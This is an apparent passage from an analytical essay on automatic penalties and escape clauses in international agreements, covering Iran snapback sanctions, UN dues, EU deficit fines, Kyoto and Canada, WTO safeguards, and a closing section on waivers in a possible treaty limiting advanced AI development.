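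Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including France and the United Kingdom, disagreed. In their view, a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said it could not proceed without agreement in the Council, and nobody put a resolution to a vote.

In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. If its notice was valid, they were, because paragraph 12 required only that 30 days pass without a resolution. But other governments ignored the announcement, and the UN did not revive the bodies that had overseen the sanctions. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The automatic rule failed because governments disagreed about whether anyone had triggered it, and Resolution 2231 had not given any court or official the job of deciding whether a notice was valid.

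### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), which had never left the deal, sent their own notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before snapback was due to lapse. France's ambassador said that Iran had enriched far more uranium than the deal allowed and had restricted inspectors' access to key sites (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

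The E3 used the 30 days to bargain. Davenport reports that they offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran agreed to resume talks with the United States, meet its obligations to inspectors and deal with its highly enriched uranium. Iran reached its arrangement with the IAEA on 9 September, but the Europeans wanted dates for access to the bombed sites. Iran's foreign minister suggested that he had made progress with France on a compromise, which the United States then refused to approve. The E3 said that Iran had not engaged seriously.

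South Korea, as Council president, introduced the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued sanctions relief for Iran, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

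On 26 September, Russia and China tried to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026. Their draft failed by the same vote count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia and Sierra Leone explained that the draft gave Iran more time without requiring specific steps in return.

The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York. They include an arms embargo, bans on uranium enrichment and on work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, asset freezes, travel bans and trade restrictions (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

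The sanctions came back by default, without anyone needing a veto. The draft of 19 September got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if all its opponents had abstained. If the Council had instead been voting on whether to impose sanctions, and the nine members that opposed the draft had supported them, Russia or China could have blocked them with a single veto.

### Was the notice valid?

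Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned. Their main argument, which Sedehi sets out in detail, is that the E3 did not complete the complaints process in the JCPOA, which is annexed to Resolution 2231. A participant had to take its complaint to a joint commission and could then take it to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before the commission considered it again. These stages could take 50 days if they ran one after another. The E3 started the process in 2020, but according to Sedehi the commission never convened and the later stages never happened. The E3 had themselves once told Iran that it could not reduce its commitments before finishing the process.

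The three governments also accuse the E3 of bad faith and of breaking the deal first, by failing to deliver the trade and finance that Iran was supposed to gain. They argue that a state that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has treated such "clean hands" arguments cautiously and has generally not accepted them. If the notice was void, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and the old sanctions ended permanently. Russia repeated this position in the Council in March 2026, according to a UN transcript.

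The British ambassador replied that snapback requires only that a participant notify the Council of an issue it believes is significant non-performance. This follows the wording of paragraph 11, which does not mention the earlier stages. The JCPOA gives the other side some support, because under it a complaint should describe the good-faith efforts made to exhaust the dispute process. The E3 have the better reading of the resolution itself, but the objection is serious.

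No court has settled the dispute. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that UN staff treat the sanctions as having returned on 27 September 2025, and that they restored the sanctions list and the web page of the committee that oversees it. Russia asked them to remove the notice from the page, arguing that UN staff should not take sides. In practice, a government's notice to restore sanctions has worked when enough other governments accepted it. Most of the Council rejected the American notice in 2020 and accepted the European one in 2025.

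The word "believes" left the decision to start snapback to the participant's own judgement. In 2025 IAEA reports supported much of what the E3 said, but the resolution did not require such reports, and a participant could have acted on weak evidence or for reasons unrelated to Iran's conduct. The drafters could have made a notice depend on a technical finding, such as certification by inspectors that Iran had exceeded the JCPOA's 300-kilogram cap on its stock of enriched uranium. Iran's allies would then have had more reason to put pressure on the inspectors, but weaker grounds to argue that the E3 had ruled on their own complaint.

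Snapback could also penalize only Iran. When the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, Iran could have sent a notice, but that would have brought back UN sanctions on Iran. Its practical remedy was to stop keeping its commitments under the deal, which it began to do about a year later.

### A committee that cannot act

When the old resolutions returned, they revived the 1737 Committee, which the Council had created in 2006 to oversee the sanctions, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. All 15 Council members sit on the committee. Its chair proposes a decision, which passes if no member objects within ten days. Russia and China, which had been unable to stop the sanctions from returning, could therefore each keep the committee from enforcing them by objecting.

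By June 2026 the committee had been able to ease the sanctions but not tighten them. It had held no meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Apparently because of Russian and Chinese opposition, it had not approved an American update to the sanctions list or the eight people whom a senior UN official had proposed for the panel. It did let through 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze, though Russia and China responded to each by writing that they did not recognise the committee.

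The Council did not agree on a chair for the committee in 2026 either. The United States in March and Colombia in June, each as Council president, drafted a report on the committee's work. Russia and China blocked both reports, but they could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. They lost the agenda vote in March by 11 to 2 with two abstentions, as Reuters (2026) reported, and the one in June by the same margin. In June Liberia suggested that UN staff report on the sanctions until the dispute was resolved.

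Unlike the committee, the panel has a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains. Its restored mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, and extending it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they did so on 17 September, when 11 members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had no members from its return until it lost its mandate.

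The United States said that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. Russia replied that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). A year earlier, Behnam Ben Taleblu, a Washington-based Iran analyst, had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the panel. Snapback has failed that test because Russia and China vetoed the panel.

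By October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). The team that replaced the North Korea panel shows that governments can monitor sanctions without the Council's approval, though with less authority.

Better drafting could have avoided part of this. Resolution 2231 reversed the default for the sanctions but left the panel under the usual rules for appointments and renewals. The drafters could have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts and kept the panel in place until the Council voted to end it. Russia and China would then have needed nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to close it.

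### Who carries out the sanctions?

Even a fully staffed panel could only have reported violations. Governments have to apply the sanctions themselves, and SBS noted that they would first need to update their own laws. The EU did so quickly, restoring some of its own measures on the Monday after snapback, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. In January 2026, the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss implementing the restored resolutions. Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026) reports that several countries there planned to accept American technical help.

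Russia said it would not enforce the sanctions, according to Middle East Eye. The United States has since accused it of breaking them. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, repeated in an editorial the charge that Russia has bought short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026. The panel's job would have been to check such claims.

China said before snapback that it would keep buying Iranian oil regardless. The Soufan Center (2025) reported that Chinese refiners had been taking more than 1.5 million barrels a day. American sanctions target these purchases, but the restored UN resolutions do not ban them, so China can preserve Iran's most important source of income without breaking the UN measures it refuses to recognise. Sedehi expects that many other governments could cite the legal dispute as a reason to do nothing.

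It is hard to tell how much snapback changed Iran's behaviour. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the United States later blockaded its ports. The war and blockade probably mattered more to Iran than the restored UN measures. Snapback did give willing governments a legal basis for action that Russia and China opposed and could have vetoed in an ordinary vote. These governments may inspect cargo going to or from Iran and seize banned goods, though CFR, an American foreign policy institute, pointed out that it was unclear who would do the inspecting.

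## What happened when automatic penalties fell due against powerful states?

Snapback restored sanctions on Iran, which has no veto in the Security Council. An automatic penalty is harder to apply to a state that pays much of an organisation's budget or could damage the organisation by leaving. Three numerical rules have applied to such states: the UN's rule on unpaid dues, the European Union's limit on budget deficits and the Kyoto Protocol's limits on emissions.

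### Two years of unpaid dues

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member "shall have no vote" in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years. A state billed $10 million a year reaches the limit when it owes $20 million. The penalty begins without an Assembly vote, though the Assembly can make an exception if the state failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. As a UN spokesman told reporters in January 2026, "it's not a decision of the Secretary-General. It's in the Charter" (China Daily, 2026).

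The Soviet Union and France tested this rule in the 1960s. The Assembly had billed all members for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and both countries refused to pay because they thought the Assembly had no right to impose such costs. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that these were expenses of the organisation, and the Assembly accepted its advice. The Soviet Union was over the two-year limit when the Assembly opened its nineteenth session in December 1964, and France crossed it a month later.

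The United States argued that the word "shall" left no choice. The Soviet Union replied that only a two-thirds vote of the Assembly could take away a member's vote, and hinted that it might leave the UN. The other members avoided the question by not holding votes, since the penalty could not apply if nobody voted. In February 1965 they even filled six seats on the Economic and Social Council by consensus, as the United Nations record of the session shows. Albania forced one vote, on a point of procedure, and the United States let the Soviet Union take part in it.

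The Assembly then adjourned for more than six months. In August the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, dropped the demand for the penalty but reserved his country's right to make its own exceptions. On 1 September the Assembly agreed, again without a formal vote, that no member would lose its vote over the Middle East and Congo bills. A press report from the time, Papers Past's *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved*, counted about a dozen debtors besides the Soviet Union and France. These smaller debtors also escaped the penalty, because the exception covered the disputed bills rather than particular countries.

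### Small debtors and a large one today

The Assembly now applies Article 19 routinely. Venezuela and eight other states had lost their votes by February 2026 (Report, *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In January 2021, Niger needed to pay only $6,733 to regain its vote, while Iran needed to pay about $16.3 million (Africanews, 2021). Iran said American sanctions prevented it from transferring the money. A year later, South Korea paid another of Iran's UN bills with Iranian funds frozen in South Korean banks.

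The hardship exception lets some poor countries keep voting despite their arrears. In 2016 delegates unanimously backed exemptions for the Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia, the United Nations reported. Losing a vote does not always make a debtor pay. The human rights group ISHR has put Venezuela's debt at almost 16 years of contributions.

In 1999, the United States came close to the arrears limit at which it would have lost its vote in the UN General Assembly, and Congress released enough money to prevent that. Congress made much of the remaining repayment conditional on a smaller American share of UN costs, and in 2000 the Assembly cut the US share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

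The United States has since come close to losing its UN vote again. It paid nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). In casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), the former UN official Eugene Chen projected that US arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the country might have to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote. These figures imply a limit on arrears of roughly $4.3 billion. Chen thought such a payment highly unlikely and expected the United States to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

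In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said the country no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). It still owed $4.26 billion at the end of the month, according to Congressional Research Service figures in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). That is just under the limit Chen's figures imply, although the exact limit depends on the full year's bills.

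The payment looks like a response to Article 19, but there were other possible reasons. The UN was running out of money to pay its staff, and President Trump was about to address the Assembly. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* reports that Washington did not immediately explain the payment. If the United States paid to keep its vote, the rule secured about $827 million, but most of the debt remained unpaid.

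The same problem will return in January 2028. Chen calculates that the United States would have to pay about a full year's bill every year to stay below the limit. Congress has also capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25% since 1994, but the UN bills the United States for 26.15%. Some arrears will therefore build up even if Congress pays everything its law allows.

The penalty would take away less from the United States than from most debtors. Article 19 applies only to voting in the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its vote and veto as a permanent member of the Security Council. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* reported that Gabon also kept its Council vote when it lost its Assembly vote, but Gabon was an elected member, and elected members serve only two years.

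### France and Germany exceed the EU's deficit limit

EU countries agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), except in unusual circumstances. Under the 1997 Stability and Growth Pact, a euro country that persistently ignored warnings would have to make an interest-free deposit, which could become a fine after two years. The first deposit was 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%, up to a maximum of 0.5% of GDP. A 4% deficit would therefore have meant a deposit of 0.3% of GDP, or about €6.5 billion for Germany in 2003.

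The formula was precise, but finance ministers had to vote at each stage before it applied. In 2002, Portugal became the first country to face the procedure. It raised its sales tax, sold assets, and got its reported deficit back below 3%. French and German deficits reached about 4% in 2003. That November, the European Commission asked ministers to find that neither country had done enough and to order specific budget cuts, the last stage before a financial penalty.

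On 25 November the proposals failed to get the necessary two-thirds of the weighted votes. France and Germany could still vote on each other's cases. The ministers then adopted conclusions that put both cases on hold, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice partly agreed with it. The court annulled the conclusions because ministers could not suspend the procedure in a way the treaty did not provide for. But it would not treat their failure to reach a majority as a decision it could annul, and it could not make them vote for the next step. Later that year the Commission decided it did not need to pursue either case further for the time being.

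France and Germany together produced about half of the euro area's output, and their neighbours had reason to avoid a fight with them. The rule also had serious economic critics, because growth was weak and spending cuts might have made it weaker. Romano Prodi, then president of the Commission, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002. In 2005 governments rewrote the pact to allow longer deadlines and give more weight to a country's circumstances.

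### A reversed vote and a fine of zero

After the euro debt crisis, the EU made penalties harder for ministers to block. Under a 2011 regulation, once ministers found that a euro country had taken no effective action, the Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine would stand unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments rejected it within ten days. The Commission could also recommend reducing or cancelling the fine in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country.

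Ministers made that finding against Spain and Portugal in July 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%. Portugal was supposed to get below 3% that year but had a deficit of 4.4%. The standard fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. The Commission recommended no fine for either country, and ministers accepted this in August. The reversed vote only made it harder for ministers to block a fine the Commission had recommended, so it couldn't force one here.

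Spain and Portugal had made painful reforms, Spain's unemployment rate was about 20%, and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. According to press reports, Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had also lobbied commissioners to spare Spain. But the Commission also spared Portugal, which had much less influence, so Spain's power cannot fully explain the decision. When asked that May why France was getting leeway on its deficit, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France".

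The EU did impose fines for false statistics under the same 2011 reforms. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over misreported debts in Salzburg. These fines were noticeable but far smaller than a standard deficit fine. The fault was also easier to judge, because nobody needed to forecast how a fine would affect a weak economy.

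The 2024 reform also made deficit fines smaller. A euro country can now owe up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until it takes effective action, to a maximum of 0.5% in total. For an economy the size of Spain's in 2016, that would be up to about €550 million every six months, instead of a single fine of €2.2 billion.

The EU has since opened cases against large countries, including France and Italy, which were among seven countries that ministers placed under the excessive deficit procedure in July 2024. Opening a case puts a country under supervision but does not itself impose a fine. Germany's planned deficit also exceeded 3% of GDP, but in November 2025 the Commission decided not to open a case because the excess came from extra defence spending, which governments had agreed to allow for. By the end of 2025 the EU had not fined any country, large or small, for an excessive deficit.

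### Kyoto's small violators and Canada

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries emission limits for 2008–12. A country that exceeded its limit, even after buying allowances from others, would have its limit for the next period cut by 1.3 times the excess. It would also lose the right to sell allowances and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance. A second rule suspended countries from emissions trading if their emissions records did not meet the Protocol's standards.

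An enforcement branch of ten people, serving as individuals and not as government representatives, applied both rules. Between 2008 and 2011 it suspended Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from trading because of faults in their emissions records. Several had spare allowances to sell and stood to lose money from the suspension. All six had regained their trading rights by the end of 2012, most within a year of being suspended.

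The branch also opened a case against Canada, in 2008, because the country's electronic registry for allowances was late. It dropped the case after Canada set up the registry, but it might have suspended Canada if the registry had still been missing on the day of the decision.

Canada's emissions were a much larger problem. It had promised to keep them an average of 6% below their 1990 level over five years, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by roughly 700 million tonnes, and the penalty would have taken about 900 million tonnes off its next limit. It could have avoided the breach by buying allowances. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the price at C$14 billion and complained that the Protocol did not bind the largest emitters, the United States and China.

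In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended. Parties had until November 2015 to buy the allowances they needed to cover their emissions, so the enforcement branch could not have penalised Canada for its excess emissions before then.

Canada could have avoided most of the penalty even if it had stayed. Like Japan and Russia, it had already refused to take on a limit for the second period, so a deduction from that limit would have meant little. The economist Scott Barrett had pointed out years earlier that a country could also postpone the penalty from one period to the next, or negotiate a looser limit to make up for it. The penalty's legal force was uncertain too, because Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any "binding consequences" and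 the parties never adopted one. Canada therefore probably left mainly to escape the cost and embarrassment of missing its target, and only secondarily to escape the penalty.

Yang points out that expulsion is a useful penalty only when membership is valuable. A country expelled from the WTO would lose trade privileges, while one expelled from an environmental treaty would be free of its burdens. The same difference applies when a country chooses to leave. Leaving Kyoto would have gained Greece and Bulgaria little because, unlike Canada, they were EU members and would still have had to meet EU climate laws.

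### Ways out of an automatic penalty

| Way out | Who used it | Whose help it needed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not voting | UN members, 1964–65 | Nearly every other member's | Most of a session's work |
| Refusing to approve the next step | EU ministers, 2003 | Enough ministers to prevent a two-thirds majority | A public split and a partly lost court case |
| Declining to propose a fine | The European Commission, 2016 | The ministers' acceptance | Less belief in later threats |
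| Rewriting the rule | EU governments, 2005 | All the other governments' | A looser rule for everyone |
| Leaving | Canada, 2011–12 | Nobody's | The benefits and reputation of membership |

Leaving is the hardest of these to prevent, because a state can do it alone. The other four require help from other states, so a state with many trading partners or allies has a better chance of using them. A powerful state can also disable the body that would act, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. A state may also do just enough to avoid the trigger, as the United States did with its UN dues in 2026. Article 19 of the UN Charter allows this, although the remaining debt is still a breach.

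The rules were automatic to different degrees. Article 19 needed no proposal or vote, so members had to stop the Assembly's ordinary business to avoid applying it. The EU's rule in 2003 had a fixed formula only at the end of a discretionary procedure, so ministers could avoid applying it by withholding their votes. In 2016 the default applied to the final vote, but the Commission still had discretion over its recommendation. The EU cases mainly show that an automatic final step is of little use if an earlier step remains discretionary.

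### Did the rules fail, or make leniency expensive?

The simplest reading of these cases is that automatic penalties fail against powerful states. The Soviet Union and France kept their votes, France and Germany paid no deposit, and Canada never lost an allowance. But Niger could lose a vote over a few thousand dollars, and Bulgaria could not sell its spare allowances. A rule that reliably penalizes only small states is enforced unequally, however neutral its wording.

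But sparing powerful states had visible political consequences. In 1964–65 it disrupted an entire Assembly session. In 2003 it divided the euro governments and led to a court ruling against them. Canada had to withdraw from the treaty openly, rather than have its breach go unnoticed in a committee's report. Under a discretionary rule, members could have spared each of these states by doing nothing.

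Publicity alone did not bring compliance. France and Germany later reduced their deficits below 3%, but only after winning more time, and stronger growth helped. Canada accepted the criticism and stayed out of Kyoto. The best evidence that a trigger can change a powerful state's behavior is that the United States paid in 1999 and 2026, when a small part of what it owed was enough to keep its vote. The EU has not imposed large deficit fines on weak states either, perhaps because governments hesitate to carry out a severe penalty against anyone when it would damage their own economies as well as the target's. This fits the theory of commitment, in which binding rules hold best when penalties are modest.

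These cases cannot show whether discretion would have done better, because they include only states that reached or approached the trigger. They leave out states that paid their dues or cut their emissions early to avoid a penalty.

| Treaty | Breaches | Violators spared | Share of violators spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Discretionary | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Under the automatic treaty, a larger share of violators escape penalties, but there are only a quarter as many breaches. A researcher who studied only the violators would therefore wrongly judge it the less effective treaty.

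A fair comparison would match similar states under similar obligations and count those that complied as well as those that did not. It would also record how much each breach mattered, how quickly it ended and how much the penalty harmed the states that imposed it. The objection that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised applies here too, since a treaty with automatic penalties may have few breaches because it requires little of its members.

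Comparing the same organisation before and after a rule change is a better test because most of the members stay the same. A researcher could compare how euro countries reacted to warnings before and after the 2011 voting reform, while allowing for the debt crisis that prompted it. UN debts allow another test. If Article 19 changes behaviour, many debtors should keep their arrears just below the two-year limit and pay most often in the weeks before it applies. A similar pattern among states that had no vote to lose, or did not value it, would suggest that something else explained the payments.

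## Do strict treaties need escape clauses?

A government that fears automatic penalties can refuse to join a treaty, or join only after negotiators have weakened the obligations. An escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation lawfully, may persuade such a government to accept a stricter treaty. But if the clause is too easy to use, governments can invoke it whenever they want to excuse a breach.

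### Why states choose weak enforcement

Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, explains why governments that want a treaty to work may still leave out courts and penalties. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages, so the victim gains what the offender loses. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, which gives the victim little or nothing, so punishment leaves the two states worse off as a pair.

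In his example, two states each gain 5 if both comply and nothing if both breach. Without a tribunal, they comply half the time, so each can expect 2.5. With a tribunal, each would lose 2 in reputation when they breach. If the tribunal raised the chance of compliance to 60%, each could expect only 2.2, which is less than without it. At 70%, each could expect 2.9. The tribunal is worth having only if it raises compliance above about 64%.

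States can also accept the penalty and promise less. Guzman imagines ambitious terms worth 100 to the parties together if no one breaches, with a 50% chance of a breach that would reduce that value by 30. These terms are worth 85 on average. Weaker terms are worth 95 without a breach and have a 10% chance of the same loss, so they average 92, and the parties choose the weaker terms.

The evidence on participation is more favorable to strict treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that precise obligations discouraged states from joining, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance and dispute settlement procedures attracted members. However, the study covered environmental treaties, which seldom threaten much punishment. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found punishment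 provisions in only 4 of 43 environmental agreements, compared with 47 of 103 economic agreements and 8 of 47 security agreements, even counting treaties that merely let a party complain to the Security Council.

Koremenos thinks some of these gaps are deliberate. The NPT specifies no punishment, even though the temptation to cheat is large. The International Coffee Agreements, by contrast, describe their punishments in detail. She suggests that governments may prefer informal punishment because it lets them be more lenient with like-minded states. Her statistical evidence is thin. It comes from 14 agreements that lacked a punishment provision when her model predicted one. The members of these agreements varied unusually widely on two measures of democracy, but not on a third.

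Powerful states also support enforcement selectively. *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties but not for Others* (Hovi and Skodvin, 2017) argues that the United States backs enforcement when it expects other countries to change their conduct more than it must change its own. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol's trade bans after adopting similar limits at home. It accepted enforcement of the Chemical Weapons Convention knowing it could veto the harshest measures in the Security Council. It stayed out of the International Criminal Court, which might have prosecuted its soldiers.

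### Putting a price on escape

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines how two governments can sustain a trade agreement when neither can foresee the pressure it will face at home. A surge of imports, for example, may make protecting an industry so valuable that a government breaks the agreement.

In the model, the governments first agree on a price for using an escape clause. In each later period, each government learns how much it would gain from a breach. It can then comply, pay to breach for that period, or breach without paying. A government that pays returns to the agreement with its reputation intact. If any government breaches without paying, cooperation ends for good.

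Suppose a party would gain 2 from a breach in an ordinary year, 6 in a hard year and 20 in a crisis. Out of ten years, seven are ordinary, two are hard and one is a crisis. Future cooperation is worth 12 to the party, so it will never pay more than 12 to stay. (In the full model this figure also depends on the price, because a treaty that its members constantly escape is worth less.)

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Hard year | Crisis |
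|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays and breaches | Pays and breaches | Pays and breaches |
| 4 | Complies | Pays and breaches | Pays and breaches |
| 8 | Complies | Complies | Pays and breaches |
| 15 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

If the penalty for a breach is 1, the treaty survives, but nobody obeys it. If the penalty is 15, a party obeys until its first crisis and then leaves. A treaty between two such parties will last about five years on average if their crises are independent. A penalty of 8 keeps both parties in the treaty and limits breaches to one year in ten.

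The right penalty for a breach also depends on how much the breach harms the other party. Suppose a breach gains the party that commits it 6 in a hard year and 12 in a crisis, and harms the other party by 10 in both cases. The gain then exceeds the harm only in a crisis, and any penalty between 6 and 12 would deter a breach in a hard year while still allowing one in a crisis.

The party pays to keep the others' cooperation, so nobody has to force it to pay, and the treaty's staff only need to confirm that it did. Payment also makes a plea of hardship more believable. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005) studies agreements in which only the government knows how much pressure it faces. Others cannot check a claim of pressure directly, but they can see whether the government was willing to pay.

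Rosendorff and Milner add that an escape clause makes a treaty easier to conclude, because governments need not fear being stuck forever with terms that turn out badly. Their model assumes two identical countries, but in practice a government that can resist pressure from its industries would want a larger penalty for using the clause than one that cannot.

### Who judges, and who pays?

Real clauses differ widely in price and in who decides whether a state may use them.

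| Clause | Who judges the claim | What escape costs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO safeguard | The importing government, subject to WTO review | Compensation or retaliation, often delayed | Usually up to eight years |
| WTO security exception | Disputed | Nothing under the clause itself | No fixed limit |
| Montreal critical-use exemption | The other parties, with expert advice | Evidence and research on alternatives | Specified years |
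| NPT withdrawal | The departing state | The benefits of membership, and possibly sanctions | Permanent |

Trade safeguards come closest to the model. GATT let a government restrict imports that seriously injured an industry, but the government had to compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. They used antidumping duties, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The comparison is loose, because antidumping duties also require a claim that foreign firms are selling too cheaply. But the WTO's founders evidently thought the penalty for using safeguards was too high. In many cases they barred retaliation for a safeguard's first three years, and they banned the informal export limits that governments had been using instead.

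The security exception is even easier to use. It lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in a war or "other emergency in international relations". Sweden once cited security to limit boot imports, according to the Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution*.

A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting goods in transit (the case is covered in the law journal note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*). Russia argued that only it could judge its own security. The panel rejected this argument, holding that the clause was "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2019). The panel then examined whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and ruled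 in Russia's favour.

The United States had supported Russia's argument, and in December 2022 it lost on the same point. WTO panels found that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not respond to a war or comparable emergency, but the United States said it would keep them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Loses Cases on Section 232 Tariffs, USMCA Auto Rules*. A month later it appealed to the WTO's empty Appellate Body. It told WTO members that it had held for over 70 years that nobody could review issues of national security (*National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative Interpretations* (2023)). Johnson calls this account of history self-serving in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. The United States stands largely alone in its view, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security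 Exception*.

China had retaliated against the same tariffs, arguing that they were really safeguards, which would have entitled it to respond. In August 2023 another panel classed them as security measures and rejected China's argument (Bernard, 2023, *USTR Applauds WTO Report on Section 232 Tariffs*). The choice of clause therefore determined whether China could lawfully retaliate at once. When a treaty has two escape clauses, governments have an obvious reason to describe their problem in terms of the one that places fewer burdens on them.

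Under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties decide whether a country gets an exemption. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005. A country could ask for an exemption for a "critical" use, such as fumigating strawberry fields. It had to show that it had no feasible alternative, that going without would significantly disrupt a market, and that it was looking for substitutes. A technical committee assessed each request, and the parties then approved a quantity for a particular year. In an emergency, a country only had to notify the Secretariat to use up to 20 tonnes.

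The United States requested such a large exemption that the parties failed to agree in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the next year. Its exemption for 2005 was about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 consumption. By 2016, the last year it received one, the exemption had fallen to about 235 tonnes. American farmers were allowed generous amounts at first, but because the United States had to keep reapplying, other governments had regular chances to reduce them.

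The NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. Canada's departure from Kyoto let it avoid a target, but North Korea left the NPT with the means to build a weapon, since it kept its reactor and some 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring.

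### When a breach may be irreversible

Pricing a breach works when the other parties can survive it and resume cooperation. Some researchers expect no such second chance with advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

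Suppose each breach in the earlier example had a 1% chance of causing harm of 100,000. The average harm per breach would be 1,000, far more than the party could gain even in a crisis. But the treaty could not set a charge for escape that reflected this danger, because the party would lose only 12 by leaving the treaty and would do that rather than accept a charge of 1,000.

Arms control treaties seldom let governments temporarily suspend their obligations. Rosendorff and Milner attribute this to weaker domestic pressure, since the public is less involved and the military often helps negotiate the terms. Another plausible reason is the danger of a single breach, because a government can remove a tariff more easily than its rivals can undo a surprise military advantage. An AI treaty might face both problems. Companies and investors would lobby for relief, as steelmakers do under trade agreements,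 and one lapse could do permanent harm.

A time-limited waiver would suit such a treaty better than a free exit. A party could ask to carry out a particular training run, and the other parties could approve it in advance with inspectors present throughout. Permission would lapse on a fixed date unless the other parties renewed it. In the example, a party that leaves during a crisis gains 20 and loses 12, so a waiver worth more than 8 would keep it in the treaty. The others could therefore refuse the most dangerous part of its request, as long as what they did allow was worth more than 8 to that party.

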